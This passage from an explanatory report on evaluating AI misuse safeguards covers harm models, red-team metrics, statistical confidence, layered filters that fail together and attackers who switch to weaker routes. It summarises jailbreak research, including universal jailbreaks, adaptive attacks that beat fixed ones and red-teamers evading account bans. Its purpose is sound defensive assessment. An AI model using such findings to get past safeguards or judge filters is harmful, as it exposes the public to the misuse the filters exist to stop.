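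With cut-offs of 60% for capability and 20% for compliance, GPT-4o was the only model in the worst group. These cut-offs are arbitrary and serve only as an illustration. A capability cut-off of 50% would have moved Claude 3.5 Sonnet from the safest group to the group of models that rely on their safeguards.

### Five steps for evaluating safeguards

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* puts these tests into a longer process. The institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, recommends that developers work through five steps:

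1. State what the safeguards must achieve, against which attackers and under what assumptions. For the example assistant, "we have a filter" wouldn't do. "The filter must prevent members of the public from getting help that leads to a serious incident" would be a start.
2. List the safeguards. System safeguards stop people who have access from getting harmful behaviour out of the model, access safeguards keep attackers out altogether, and maintenance safeguards keep the others working over time. The example company would have one entry, a system safeguard, and nothing for its contractor platform.
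3. Document the evidence that the safeguards are sufficient, such as red-team results, runs on existing sets of harmful prompts, and automated attacks. Outside parties should gather some of this evidence or review it.
4. Plan regular reassessment, because new jailbreaks can weaken a safeguard that was adequate on release day.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the reassessment plan together justify the claim in step 1, and share the reasoning with outsiders who can criticise it.

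A developer could complete all five steps and still not know whether a success rate of 5% is good enough. In *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, the institute describes this as choosing which metrics to use and what thresholds to set for a given level of risk. The institute answers with a worked safety case that its staff wrote with outside researchers.

### From hours of effort to expected harm

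*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical developer who has to show that the expected harm from an assistant stays below a threshold. The attacker is a novice with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. An "attempt" means more than two weeks of trying to cause large-scale harm.

First, experts on the threat write a set of harmful requests. The set should cover each stage of causing the harm, in roughly the proportions a real attacker would need. If the real requests are too dangerous to show to testers, the developer can substitute safer ones but must justify doing so. The people building the safeguards don't see the set, so they can't tune the safeguards to it.

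Red-teamers then try to get the requests answered. They can word the requests however they like, make them in any order and piece together an answer from several replies. A grader scores each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for an answer as helpful as the one the assistant gave in the controls-off test, which the grader needs as a reference.

For each red-teamer, the developer plots hours spent against requests fulfilled. The later the curve climbs, the more time an attacker needs to get past the safeguards. The developer then combines the individual curves and extrapolates the result to more hours than any red-teamer worked.

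The developer tests account bans separately. If it kept banning its own red-teamers, they would spend much of their time opening new accounts and less looking for weaknesses. So in the main test, the developer leaves their accounts open, tells them when the system would have banned them, and adds a time penalty for each ban. A second red team estimates the penalty by trying to get past the identity checks for new accounts. If a red-teamer spends 10 hours on a request and triggers three bans, and a new account takes 8 hours to obtain, the request is recorded on the curve as taking 34 hours.

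The harm model then converts time into risk:

risk = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *a* is the number of attempts a year and *D* is the damage from a successful one. The function *f*(*t*) describes how long attackers are willing to keep going, and *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after time *t*. Safeguards act on *p*(*t*) by making the same progress take longer:

*p*(with safeguards, at time *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*(without safeguards, at time *r*/*Q*)

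An attacker who needs *r* answers and can use *Q* of them a day would take *r*/*Q* days with an unprotected assistant. The safeguards add *E*(*r*) days of evasion. The developer calculates the risk with the protected assistant and subtracts the risk that would exist with no assistant at all, since some people would succeed anyway. (The paper's printed equation for the no-assistant case contains the success curve for the unprotected assistant. It looks like a misprint, because the definitions call for the other curve.)

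This example uses invented figures for the example assistant's public chat. Suppose 100 people a year attempt serious harm through it. Each can use three answers a day, the rate Clymer and colleagues assume, and needs two-thirds of a day to get each answer past the filter. Every day of useful progress then requires two more days of evasion, so they make as much progress in 60 days with the filter as they would in 20 days without it.

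| Days a person will spend | People a year | Chance of success with no assistant | With the unfiltered assistant | With the filtered assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 60 | 30 | 1% | 7% | 1% |
| 180 | 10 | 4% | 40% | 7% |
| Expected incidents | | 0.7 | 6.7 | 1.0 |

Subtracting the 0.7 incidents that would happen anyway leaves 6.0 without the filter and 0.3 with it. These are the same figures the public chat had at the start, and the filter gets credit for removing 95% of the risk. In this version, it reduces risk by making harm take three times as long, so that most people give up first, rather than by blocking a fixed share of requests.

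The same model can estimate how quickly a developer must react when safeguards fail. Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak, one that makes the assistant answer any question as if it had no safeguards, appearing after release. With their example parameters, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, because attackers still needed time to use what they had gained. The developer in their example promises to fix or restrict the assistant within one month, which is soon enough. One month would be too slow for an attack that takes only days, and Clymer and colleagues leave such threats as an open problem.

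### Who attacks, and how long they persist

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the harm model and acknowledge that some are false, although a developer can compensate by choosing cautious values. They call it a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. Two inputs, who attacks and how long they persist, can change the result a great deal even if the safeguards stay the same.

The first uncertain input is how long people persist. If 10 of the 30 people in the middle row would keep going for 180 days, the filtered assistant leads to 0.6 extra incidents a year instead of 0.3. The filter's percentage falls only from 95% to 93%, because the unfiltered risk rises too. An assessor who looked only at the percentage would miss that the harm had doubled. Nobody has good data on how long such people persist, since those who give up rarely tell anyone. The example safety case relies on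 expert surveys for this input. For several of its main claims, including that the request set is representative, the only evidence it lists is "expert assessment".

The model also treats attempts as independent, but attackers share what they find. Suppose one person posts a working bypass online and only the 10 most persistent people use it. Their chance of success returns to 40%, and the extra incidents rise from 0.3 to 3.6 a year for as long as the bypass works. To allow for this, Clymer and colleagues want the red team to keep searching after release and to be allowed to look for jailbreaks on social media and buy them on black markets, as an attacker could.

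Novices may be the wrong attackers to model. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) cites reports of a terrorist group using AI models in its operations and of states using them in cyberattacks. Such attackers have more money, more skill and far more patience than the novice with $30,000. The safety case covers them with a separate claim that the assistant can't add significant risk except by helping novices along one route. That may be true of a model that knows only what any expert already knows, but it becomes harder to defend as models overtake experts. An assessor who can't accept the claim has no figure for the risk from skilled attackers.

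Finally, the model's baseline is a world without the assistant, but that world still contains other assistants. Timm and colleagues warn that someone refused by one AI model can try another. If a poorly protected rival offers the same help, the figure in the table's "no assistant" column rises towards 6.7, and the example assistant's own contribution shrinks towards zero whether or not it has a filter. Competitor-based pass lines have the same problem, so the company should report its result both with and without rivals' products in the baseline.

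### Four ways to report a red-team result

Few red-team reports go as far as a harm model. Most use one or more of four simpler measures, which respond differently to a partial control:

| Measure | Useful for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Whether anyone found a complete bypass | Spotting a control that has failed outright | Ignores every attack that falls short of the definition |
| Success rate (share of harmful attempts that work) | Comparing versions on the same prompts | Depends on the choice of prompts and attacks |
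| Score per response, from 0 to 1 | Recording half-useful answers | An average can hide a few complete answers |
| Hours of expert effort | Estimating which attackers a control would deter | Depends on the testers' skill, tools and pay |

Asking whether a system's safeguards can be completely bypassed has become less informative, because for many systems the answer is yes. The AI Security Institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested. But the effort needed still differs between systems. For biological misuse, the institute's experts needed 40 times as long to break one model as to break another released six months earlier. Effort can also vary within a single model. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the website of the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, gives about 5 hours for one model's biological safeguards and about 10 minutes for other harmful subjects. Quoting only the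 5 hours would overstate the model's protection on most subjects.

People also disagree about what counts as a complete bypass. Clymer and colleagues require a technique that recovers the unprotected model's answer to any question. Timm and colleagues count an attack as universal if it works on three-quarters of the requests in one subject. The definition can decide a public argument. When a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the company replied that the attack wasn't a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*.

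Anthropic has since published a draft scale that grades a cyber jailbreak from 0 to 4 instead. The grade combines how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. The company illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a software flaw disclosed in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to the flaw before anyone else knew of it would have been serious, but the same jailbreak scores 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw.

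Success rates and bypass counts can give opposite impressions of the same model. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that a launch candidate of the model refused only 66% of high-risk biology prompts, while the best models refuse over 90%. Both results can be right, because the prompts were different, the safeguards may have changed between the tests, and a model can answer a third of one set of prompts without having any one weakness that opens up a whole subject. An assessor who saw only one report would get the wrong impression of the model.

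Another limitation of a success rate is that it measures attempts, not people. If a filter stops 95% of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 14 times has about an even chance of getting through. Incidents fall by 95% only if people give up after the first refusal or if, as in the harm model, the extra time deters them.

The score for each response depends on the grader, usually another AI model. Timm and colleagues compared their grader with human judgements on 600 responses. The grader wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless responses as successful attacks and missed 23.6% of the real successes. If these error rates were the same for every attack, an attack would have to work on about 98% of requests to reach a recorded score of 75%, so the true number of universal jailbreaks could be well above the reported number. When failures are rare, the recorded rate can instead be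 too high. A recorded failure rate of 5% would correspond to a true rate of about 3.6%, because false alarms would make up nearly half of the recorded failures.

Some reports express effort in money or computing time. Timm and colleagues estimated that finding a universal jailbreak with their own toolkit cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For the models on which they found none, their summary gives a lower bound of more than $14,000. OpenAI reported more than 700,000 GPU hours (time on AI chips) of automated searching for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. The dollar figures indicate how hard the safeguards were to break, but an assessor can't give credit for OpenAI's search effort without knowing what the search found.

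For the example assistant, the most useful result would be an effort curve for each route, reported with the success rate and any complete bypasses. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* similarly recommends that developers report how easily people can bypass safeguards and how the model performs once they have, separately for each major way of offering the model.

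### A clean headline with partial failures underneath

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) shows how much an all-or-nothing definition can leave out. The team, at Anthropic, tested four successive filter systems that protect Claude models against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They paid outside red-teamers up to $35,000 for attacks that would work on eight target questions. An answer counted as a success if it contained at least half the detail that a model without safeguards gives.

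The headline result for the final system is that nobody got all eight questions answered, in about 198,000 attempts and an estimated 1,736 hours. The authors also counted "high-risk vulnerabilities", meaning attacks that succeeded on more than five of the eight:

| Filter system | Red-team attempts | Attacks that answered all eight questions | Attacks that answered more than five | High-risk attacks per million attempts |
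|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 4 | 13 | 18.7 |
| Single filter reading the whole exchange | 226,000 | 1 | 2 | 8.9 |
| Two-stage filter | 569,000 | 0 | 5 | 8.8 |
| Final system | 198,000 | 0 | 1 | 5.1 |

The last two systems have perfect records on the all-or-nothing measure, but the wider count includes six attacks on them that each got useful answers to at least six of the eight questions. Timm and colleagues call a jailbreak universal if it succeeds on at least three-quarters of the questions, which here means six. Under their definition, the same evidence could show six universal jailbreaks instead of none, leaving aside differences in how the two teams graded answers.

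Cunningham and colleagues helpfully published both columns, but more partial failures may lie below the second cut-off. An attack that answered five questions in full doesn't count as high-risk, and neither does one that obtained 49% of the detail on all eight, although the latter might help an attacker more than one that barely succeeded on six. The payment scheme probably also left fewer partial attacks on record. For the last two systems, the company raised the reward for universal attacks and lowered it for attacks that answered fewer questions, so red-teamers had less reason to develop or submit partial ones.

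The two-stage filter's perfect record also has an exception. According to a footnote, expert red-teamers working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. The record therefore applies only to the bounty programme's testers, working under its incentives.

The fall from 8.8 to 5.1 high-risk attacks per million attempts is weak evidence that the final system is stronger than the two-stage one. At the earlier rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 such attacks on average, and would produce one or none almost half the time by chance. Four of the eight questions were also replaced before the two-stage filter was tested, which makes comparisons with the first two systems less exact. An assessor could fairly credit the newer filters with improving on the previous generation, but shouldn't rely on the exact ratio between any two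 rows.

### How many trials a claim needs

A control can also pass a small test by chance. If it stops a share *e* of harmful attempts and the attempts are independent, the probability that it stops all of *n* attempts is *eⁿ*. A control that is 95% effective has about a 4.8% chance (0.95⁵⁹) of stopping 59 attempts in a row, and a weaker control has a smaller chance. So 59 trials without a failure support a claim of at least 95% effectiveness at 95% confidence. A claim of at least 99% effectiveness at the same confidence requires 299 trials without a failure.

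| Effectiveness claimed, at 95% confidence | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |

Running *n* trials without a failure rules out failure rates above about 3/*n*. Each extra nine of reliability takes about ten times as many trials, and showing 99.9% reliability takes nearly 3,000.

A filter that is 95% effective has only about a 1 in 20 chance of getting through 59 trials without a failure, and even a 99% effective filter has only a 55% chance. A single failure in 59 trials therefore means there isn't enough evidence for the 95% claim, but it doesn't show that the control is less effective than that. The assessor can ask for more trials. The company should fix the number of trials and the permitted failures beforehand, because if it keeps testing until the figures look good, the stated confidence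 no longer holds.

When some attempts do get through, the assessor should carry the uncertainty in the failure rate into the risk estimate. Suppose the 95% figure for the example assistant's public chat came from a test in which 2 of 40 harmful attempts succeeded. A 95% confidence interval for the failure rate (by Wilson's method, which Timm and colleagues also use) runs from 1.4% to 16.5%. With an inherent risk of 6 incidents a year, the residual risk on that route could be anywhere from 0.08 to 0.99 incidents a year. At the top of that range, the public chat alone would use almost the whole allowance of 1.0. If 20 of 400 attempts had succeeded, the rate would still be 5%, but the range would narrow to between 0.20 and 0.46, which is within the limit of 0.5 per route that the company tried earlier.

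Grading errors increase the number of trials needed. If the grader misses 23.6% of successful attacks, a run in which it finds none needs 77 trials instead of 59 to support 95% effectiveness, and 391 instead of 299 to support 99%. The trials must also be independent. Fifty-nine rewordings of one request are closer to one trial than to 59, because a filter that recognises the first will probably recognise the rest.

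### Why attackers who adapt break the arithmetic

All these figures assume that the test attempts are a random sample of the attempts the control will face. That can be reasonable for accidents, where the next user's request doesn't depend on what the filter did with the last one. But someone who means harm learns from each refusal and changes the next attempt. Once an attempt works, they use it again and may pass it on.

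Suppose a filter stops everything except one unusual kind of request, which makes up 1 in 1,000 of the prompts in a test set. A random sample of 299 prompts would miss that kind of request 74% of the time, and in those cases the assessor would record at least 99% effectiveness. That figure would be correct for random prompts, but the filter would do nothing to stop someone who had found the gap.

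Timm and colleagues' results show that random and expert testing can give very different estimates. They ran 1,000 attacks that a program had assembled at random from a stock of known techniques, and 500 that one experienced red-teamer had assembled from the same stock. Against Grok 4.5, 63 of the random attacks (about 6%) and 385 of the expert's (77%) were universal in at least one subject. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 18 (about 2%) and 231 (46%). An assessor who sampled at random would have concluded that Grok's safeguards resist 94% of such attacks, even though someone with experience could get past them more often than not.

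Even the expert's attacks were fixed in advance. The paper left out methods that adjust an attack according to the model's replies because running them at that scale was too expensive, but it notes that they can be particularly effective against the best-protected models. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) supports this. It ran four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful aims and found that the two models almost completely resisted requests disguised in fixed ways. Most of the remaining successes came from attacks that adapted over repeated tries.

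The same caution applies to the models with clean records. FAR.AI's own summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), calls the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health". If 1,000 random attacks include no universal jailbreak, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 attacks of that kind are universal. But the techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways. If the sample represented those combinations evenly, 300,000 universal jailbreaks could exist without contradicting the result.

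For the example assistant, the company could use random sampling to check that the filter handles ordinary harmful requests and to catch new versions that perform worse. It should base its estimate of how much the filter reduces deliberate misuse on tests by skilled people who can adapt their attacks, and record how many hours they spent and how far they got. If they get past the public chat's filter in an afternoon, 299 trials without a failure don't justify entering 95% in the risk table.

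## Adding up several partial controls

A company that has measured each of its controls still needs one figure for the whole system, because that is what its safety goal limits. The example assistant's total of 1.6 expected serious incidents a year is one case of a general formula:

residual risk = Σ *Iᵢ* × *mᵢ*

Here *Iᵢ* is the inherent risk of sub-risk *i*, and *mᵢ* is the fraction of that risk that remains after all its controls are applied. A sub-risk with no controls has an *m* of 1. A filter that stops 95% of attempts gives an *m* of 0.05, but if it runs on only half the accounts, *m* rises to 1 − 0.5 × 0.95, or about 0.53.

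The sum is right only if every sub-risk uses the same unit, no incident appears under two of them, and blocking someone on one route adds no risk to another. People who mean harm can switch to another route when one is blocked, and the total can then more than double.

### Three summaries of the same assistant

An assessor who wants one percentage for the example assistant's filter can get three very different answers from the same figures.

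| Summary | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average of the filter's effectiveness on the three routes | 62% | How well does the filter do on a typical route, if every route counts equally? |
| Risk-weighted reduction | 84% | How much of the expected harm has the filter removed? |
| Weakest route | 0% | How much protection does someone face who picks the easiest way in? |

The assessor can check only the risk-weighted figure against the goal, because the other figures can't be converted into residual risk.

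The plain average is rarely worth reporting. Suppose the company rearranged its filters so that the public chat had none, the developer interface kept its 90% filter and the contractor platform got the 95% one. The average would still be 62%, but expected incidents would rise to 6.35 a year, about four times as many as before.

The weakest-route figure has the opposite fault, because it would stay at 0% even if the company switched off its filter everywhere and expected incidents rose from 1.6 to 10. But 0% is accurate for someone who already has access to the contractor platform.

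### Where the next improvement counts

Suppose the company can afford only one improvement. It can raise the filter on the public chat from 95% to 99%, or it can install a 90% filter on the contractor platform.

| Version | Total | At most 1.0? | Plain average | Risk-weighted | Weakest route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current assistant | 1.6 | Fail | 62% | 84% | 0% |
| Public chat filter raised to 99% | 1.36 | Fail | 63% | 86% | 0% |
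| 90% filter on the contractor platform | 0.7 | Pass | 92% | 93% | 90% |

Improving the controls on a route can remove only the risk still left there, which is 0.3 incidents a year on the public chat and 1.0 on the contractor platform. The public chat carries most of the inherent risk, and each extra percentage point there prevents 0.06 incidents a year, against 0.01 on the contractor platform. But the filter has only five points left to gain on the public chat.

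The engineers who raised the filter to 99% could truthfully report that they had cut its failures by four-fifths, but the total would fall by 15% and the assistant would still fail. Their claim would also be harder to prove, since showing 99% effectiveness takes about ten times as many trials as showing 90%.

### Two controls on the same route

Companies often put several controls on one route. Bengio and colleagues describe a system that combines a safety-trained model with input filters, output filters and content monitors. They say such layering may be necessary because each safeguard has limits.

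Suppose the example company adds a second filter to its developer interface, and each filter misses 10% of harmful requests. If the filters fail independently, the second misses 10% of the requests that the first missed. Together they miss 1% of harmful requests, and the risk on that route falls from 0.3 to 0.03 incidents a year.

Multiplying failure rates makes a long stack of controls look very safe, but the result holds only if the failures are independent. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) consider ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together one time in ten billion if the failures are independent, but 10% of the time if they are perfectly correlated, in which case using ten techniques is no safer than using one.

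Real controls usually fall somewhere in between. Engineers often describe the overlap with the beta-factor model, which Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, trace to K. N. Fleming in 1975. Beta (*β*) is the share of a component's failures that come from a cause it has in common with the others. For two filters that each miss a share *q* of requests, the share that gets past both is approximately:

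((1 − *β*) × *q*)² + *β* × *q*

The first term covers requests that both filters miss for separate reasons, and the second covers shared failures. If each filter misses 10% of harmful requests and a fifth of each one's failures are shared, the two together let through 0.08² + 0.02 = 0.0264, or 2.64%. That is more than two and a half times the 1% they would let through if their failures were independent, and it leaves 0.08 incidents a year on the developer interface instead of 0.03.

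| Share of failures in common (*β*) | Two filters miss | Three filters miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| 20% | 2.6% | 2.1% |
| 50% | 5.3% | 5.0% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% |

When a fifth of failures are shared, the third filter hardly helps, because adding similar filters can't get the total failure rate below the shared 2%. This estimate may be too pessimistic for long stacks. Rausand and Lundteigen point out that the model assumes a common cause disables every component at once, whereas a real one might disable two filters and leave another working.

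To estimate beta, engineers look for what the components have in common, such as a design, software, maintenance staff or written procedures. AI filters might share an underlying model, training examples or the written policy that defines a harmful request. Engineers also use checklists, such as the one in IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems. That checklist gives beta values from 1% to 10% for sensors and for the valves or switches that act on their signals. Rausand and Lundteigen report complaints that its questions are ambiguous and its scores seem arbitrary.

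Field data suggest that engineers have underestimated shared failures. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. They proposed betas of 11% to 20% for the main types of equipment, compared with 5% to 7% in the industry's data handbook. Rates varied widely between installations, and some had no shared failures for certain equipment. A beta taken from another plant is therefore a weak basis for credit, and one taken from valves and gas detectors is an even weaker basis for crediting AI filters.

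### When process engineers give credit for a layer

Chemical plants and refineries deal with overlap more strictly. They use layer of protection analysis (LOPA), a method for deciding which safeguards count towards a risk target. *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026) says the method has been in general use since a textbook came out in 2001.

The calculation, as the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) outlines it, combines the frequency of an event that could start an accident with the probability that each credited layer of protection fails when needed. Suppose the level gauge on a fuel tank sticks once in ten years. An operator who hears an alarm fails to stop the filling one time in ten, and an automatic shut-off valve fails one time in 100. The tank then overflows once in 10,000 years (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 a year). But if the alarm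 takes its reading from the gauge that stuck, it never sounds, and the tank overflows once in 1,000 years.

British guidance written after the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot, *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, sets conditions that a layer must meet before an analyst can credit it:

- It must be effective. The layer has to detect the danger, determine what to do and act in time, without help from any other layer. An alarm on its own does only the first of these, so the analyst can count it as an enhancement to another layer but not as a layer.
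- It must be independent of the other layers and of the event that starts the accident. In the simplest version of the method, a shared sensor, valve or operator is enough to disqualify it.
- It must be auditable, which includes realistic tests that would reveal if its performance had slipped.

The guidance still lets an analyst give credit to a layer that shares parts with the plant's ordinary control system, even when a fault in that system started the trouble. The analyst must demonstrate sufficient independence, and the credit is limited to a tenfold reduction in risk.

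*Qualifying Safeguards as IPLs for LOPA*, a technical note from the consultancy Primatech, advises crediting only one safeguard when a common cause can disable several. A cautious analyst credits the one most likely to fail. The note adds that a safeguard can qualify in one scenario and not in another. In the example, an identity check on the contractor platform would qualify as a safeguard against a stranger, but not against a contractor with a valid login.

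This strict rule counts only one of the two filters on the developer interface, which gives an estimate that 10% of harmful requests get through. The beta-factor model gives 2.64%, and plain multiplication gives 1%. *Dependent, independent, and pseudo‐independent protection layers in risk analysis* (2015) argues for something in between, since assuming independence can be too optimistic and ignoring a partly dependent layer is pessimistic. That seems right when there is data on the overlap. Without such data, an AI assessor has good reason to start from the strict rule, because the company can earn the extra credit by testing its filters together.

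Process engineers also disagree about how to treat several causes of one accident. Chambers, in a paper for the Institution of Chemical Engineers, discusses whether to compare the causes with the target separately or together. The choice decides the verdict for the example assistant, because none of its three routes exceeds 1.0 alone, but together they do. Comparing them separately makes a mistake that the fuel storage guidance warns against, which is applying a target for all hazards to a single event. The guidance also warns against ignoring common-cause failures.

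### Whether AI safeguards fail together

Until recently, AI developers had little evidence on how partial controls add up. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth".

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured this for safeguards on AI agents, systems that act on a user's behalf, for example by running commands on a computer. Each safeguard checked a proposed action and either allowed or blocked it. One used fixed rules to look for patterns in the text, and four were AI models acting as judges. Of the 1,119 actions in the test, 560 were ones the safeguards should block.

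| Pair of safeguards | Each misses alone | Expected to miss together if independent | Missed together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Fixed rules and an AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

When one of the two judges missed an action, the other missed it about half the time. In the beta-factor formula, that corresponds to a beta of roughly 46%, far above Hauge and colleagues' values for oil and gas equipment. If the misses of the filters on the example assistant's developer interface overlapped as much, the second filter would cut the risk on that route from 0.3 to about 0.15, not 0.03.

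The fixed rules and the judge both missed an action at a rate very close to what would be expected if their misses were independent. This is limited evidence, since it rests on seven joint misses, and Yang concludes only that the test detected no overlap. The rules also missed 53% of harmful actions in a collection on subjects they didn't cover, and a layer that lets through about half of what reaches it is a poor backstop even if its misses are independent. Nobody in the test adapted their actions to get past the safeguards, but an attacker who knew the rules could write actions that none of them matched.

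A layer's score on its own was a poor guide to how much it added to the stack. Yang gave the rule layer an extra set of rules, which cut its miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% under the stricter of two ways of counting. The stack as a whole caught nothing new, because the judges were already stopping the actions that the extra rules caught. An audit that awards points for each control can therefore credit a company twice for the same protection.

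The two ways of counting differed in how they treated referrals to a human reviewer. One judge referred 47 of the 560 harmful actions, so its miss rate was 1.4% if referrals counted as catches and 9.8% if they didn't. Under the fuel storage guidance, whether a referral counts would depend on whether someone is there to act on it. If the example company's filter sends doubtful requests to a safety team that doesn't read them until Monday morning, referrals made over the weekend don't stop anything.

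Buying the second safeguard from a different supplier may not help much. Yang found no advantage from mixing vendors among the pairs of judges with reliable records. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a study of 224 programming problems in which programs written by different AI models failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Combining five programs by majority vote gave less than half the gain in reliability that independent failures would have allowed. Knight and Leveson had shown decades earlier that human programmers working separately from one specification also make mistakes in the same hard places.

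The reason for the overlap is less clear. Some cases are difficult for every safeguard, and Yang estimates that this explains 32% to 62% of the judges' overlap, depending on the method. In a theoretical analysis, Dung and Mai compared seven techniques for making AI models behave as intended with seven general ways such techniques could fail, and tentatively concluded that many of the techniques share failure modes. They recommend that researchers often prioritize techniques that fail differently from the rest, even over more reliable ones.

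For scoring, the size of the overlap matters more than its cause, and the company can measure it directly by running the second filter on only the harmful requests that the first filter missed. If the second filter misses 10% of these, the same as its miss rate on harmful requests in general, the company has evidence for multiplying the two miss rates. If the second filter misses half, it should get credit for halving the risk left by the first filter. Measuring the overlap well takes a large test, because a first filter that misses 5% of harmful requests produces only 50 misses from 1,000 attempts.

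Even then, the company should test the whole stack as it will run in the product. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) found that estimates based on testing each safeguard separately understated what the full stack let through, in every comparison precise enough to tell. The company should also count how many harmless requests the stack refuses. A request has to pass every filter, so two filters that each wrongly refuse 2% of ordinary requests can together refuse nearly 4%. If customers complain, the company may loosen both filters.

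### When blocked users move to another route

Some people whose attempts are blocked will try another route, which criminologists call displacement. The arithmetic so far has left this out. The example assistant's filter prevents 8.4 expected incidents a year, 5.7 on the public chat and 2.7 on the developer interface, but it doesn't cover the contractor platform. If a quarter of the blocked attempts move there and succeed as often as they would have without a filter, they add 2.1 incidents. The total rises from 1.6 to 3.7, and the reduction falls from 84% to 63%.

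| Share of blocked attempts that move | Incidents added on the contractor platform | Total | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.6 | 84% |
| 10% | 0.84 | 2.44 | 76% |
| 25% | 2.1 | 3.7 | 63% |
| 50% | 4.2 | 5.8 | 42% |
| All | 8.4 | 10 | 0% |

The table runs from the risk-weighted summary (84%), which is right if nobody moves to the weakest route, to the weakest-route summary (0%), which is right if everybody does. An assessor who chooses between them is therefore also making an assumption about how many people move.

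Displacement also changes how many incidents the next control prevents. With a 90% filter on the contractor platform, the quarter of blocked attempts that move add only 0.21 incidents a year, and the total is 0.91, which still passes. The filter prevents 2.79 incidents a year, about three times the 0.9 it would prevent if nobody moved. The assistant would continue to pass until about 36% of blocked attempts moved, leaving aside anyone who moves a second time. A 60% filter would bring the total to exactly 1.0 if nobody moved, but with a quarter moving the total would be 1.84, which fails.

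Small routes need particular care because they can matter much more once the company has protected the others than their inherent risk suggests. A contractor platform with only 0.01 expected incidents a year would leave the assistant well within its goal, but that figure covers only the people who use the platform today. If a quarter of the blocked attempts moved there, the total would be 2.71, and fewer than one in twenty would be enough to push the assistant over its limit.

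How many people move to another platform after a refusal depends first on what they want. Someone planning a crime has a reason to move, but someone who would get dangerous medical advice by accident doesn't, because they aren't looking for it. The company should therefore separate accidents from deliberate misuse before it applies any percentage, because if a quarter of all blocked attempts move elsewhere, that could be half of the deliberate ones.

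They also need access to another route. A member of the public can't use the contractor platform without a contract or a stolen login, while a firm on the developer interface may already have staff with contractor accounts. If half the blocked attempts on the developer interface moved and none of those on the public chat did, the total would be 2.95. A second route that takes a minute to reach will also attract people who would never spend a week on it. If a refusal names the rule it applied, people may infer that another route is worth trying.

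The company can check its guess against its own records. If the rate of harmful requests on the contractor platform jumps in the weeks after the filter starts on the public chat, some people have probably moved there. Comparing the rate with the number of active contractors would help rule out ordinary growth. A flat rate is weaker evidence that no one has moved, since people who intend serious harm are few and may take months to find the gap.

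Some will leave the company's products and can turn to a rival's assistant or to an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Bengio and colleagues see fundamental limits to how thoroughly developers can safeguard such models. These departures don't affect the verdict, because the example company's goal covers only its own three routes, but they limit what the company can claim. It can say that its filter prevents 8.4 incidents a year on its own platforms, but not that the public faces 8.4 fewer incidents a year as a result.

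### Choosing a rule

The right way to combine the routes depends mostly on whether the people who cause harm can choose between them.

- A sum suits accidental harm, and deliberate harm where switching routes is difficult. If some people can switch, the assessor should add an estimate of displacement to the total and state the percentage used.
- A weakest-route rule suits cases where people can choose freely and one success does all the damage. A thief needs only one copy of a model's parameters, so a company that stores ten copies and protects nine of them perfectly hasn't removed 90% of the risk from a thief who can look for the tenth.
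- A floor, meaning a minimum level of protection on every route, suits cases where people might move but nobody knows how many. It also suits cases where each route exposes a different group of people.

The example assistant needs both a floor on each route and a limit of 1.0 on the total, with displacement included. If every route had a filter that stopped 80% of attempts, the assistant would meet an 80% floor but still lead to 2.0 incidents a year. A 90% floor would guarantee a total of no more than 1.0 only if nobody moved to another route after being blocked and the estimate of 10 for the inherent risk was right. A 90% filter on the contractor platform would meet a 90% floor and keep the total at 0.91 if a quarter of blocked attempts moved.

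A floor can also waste money on a route that hardly anyone could use to cause harm. Exempting such a route is reasonable if the company can show that blocked users can't reach it, but low traffic alone isn't enough.

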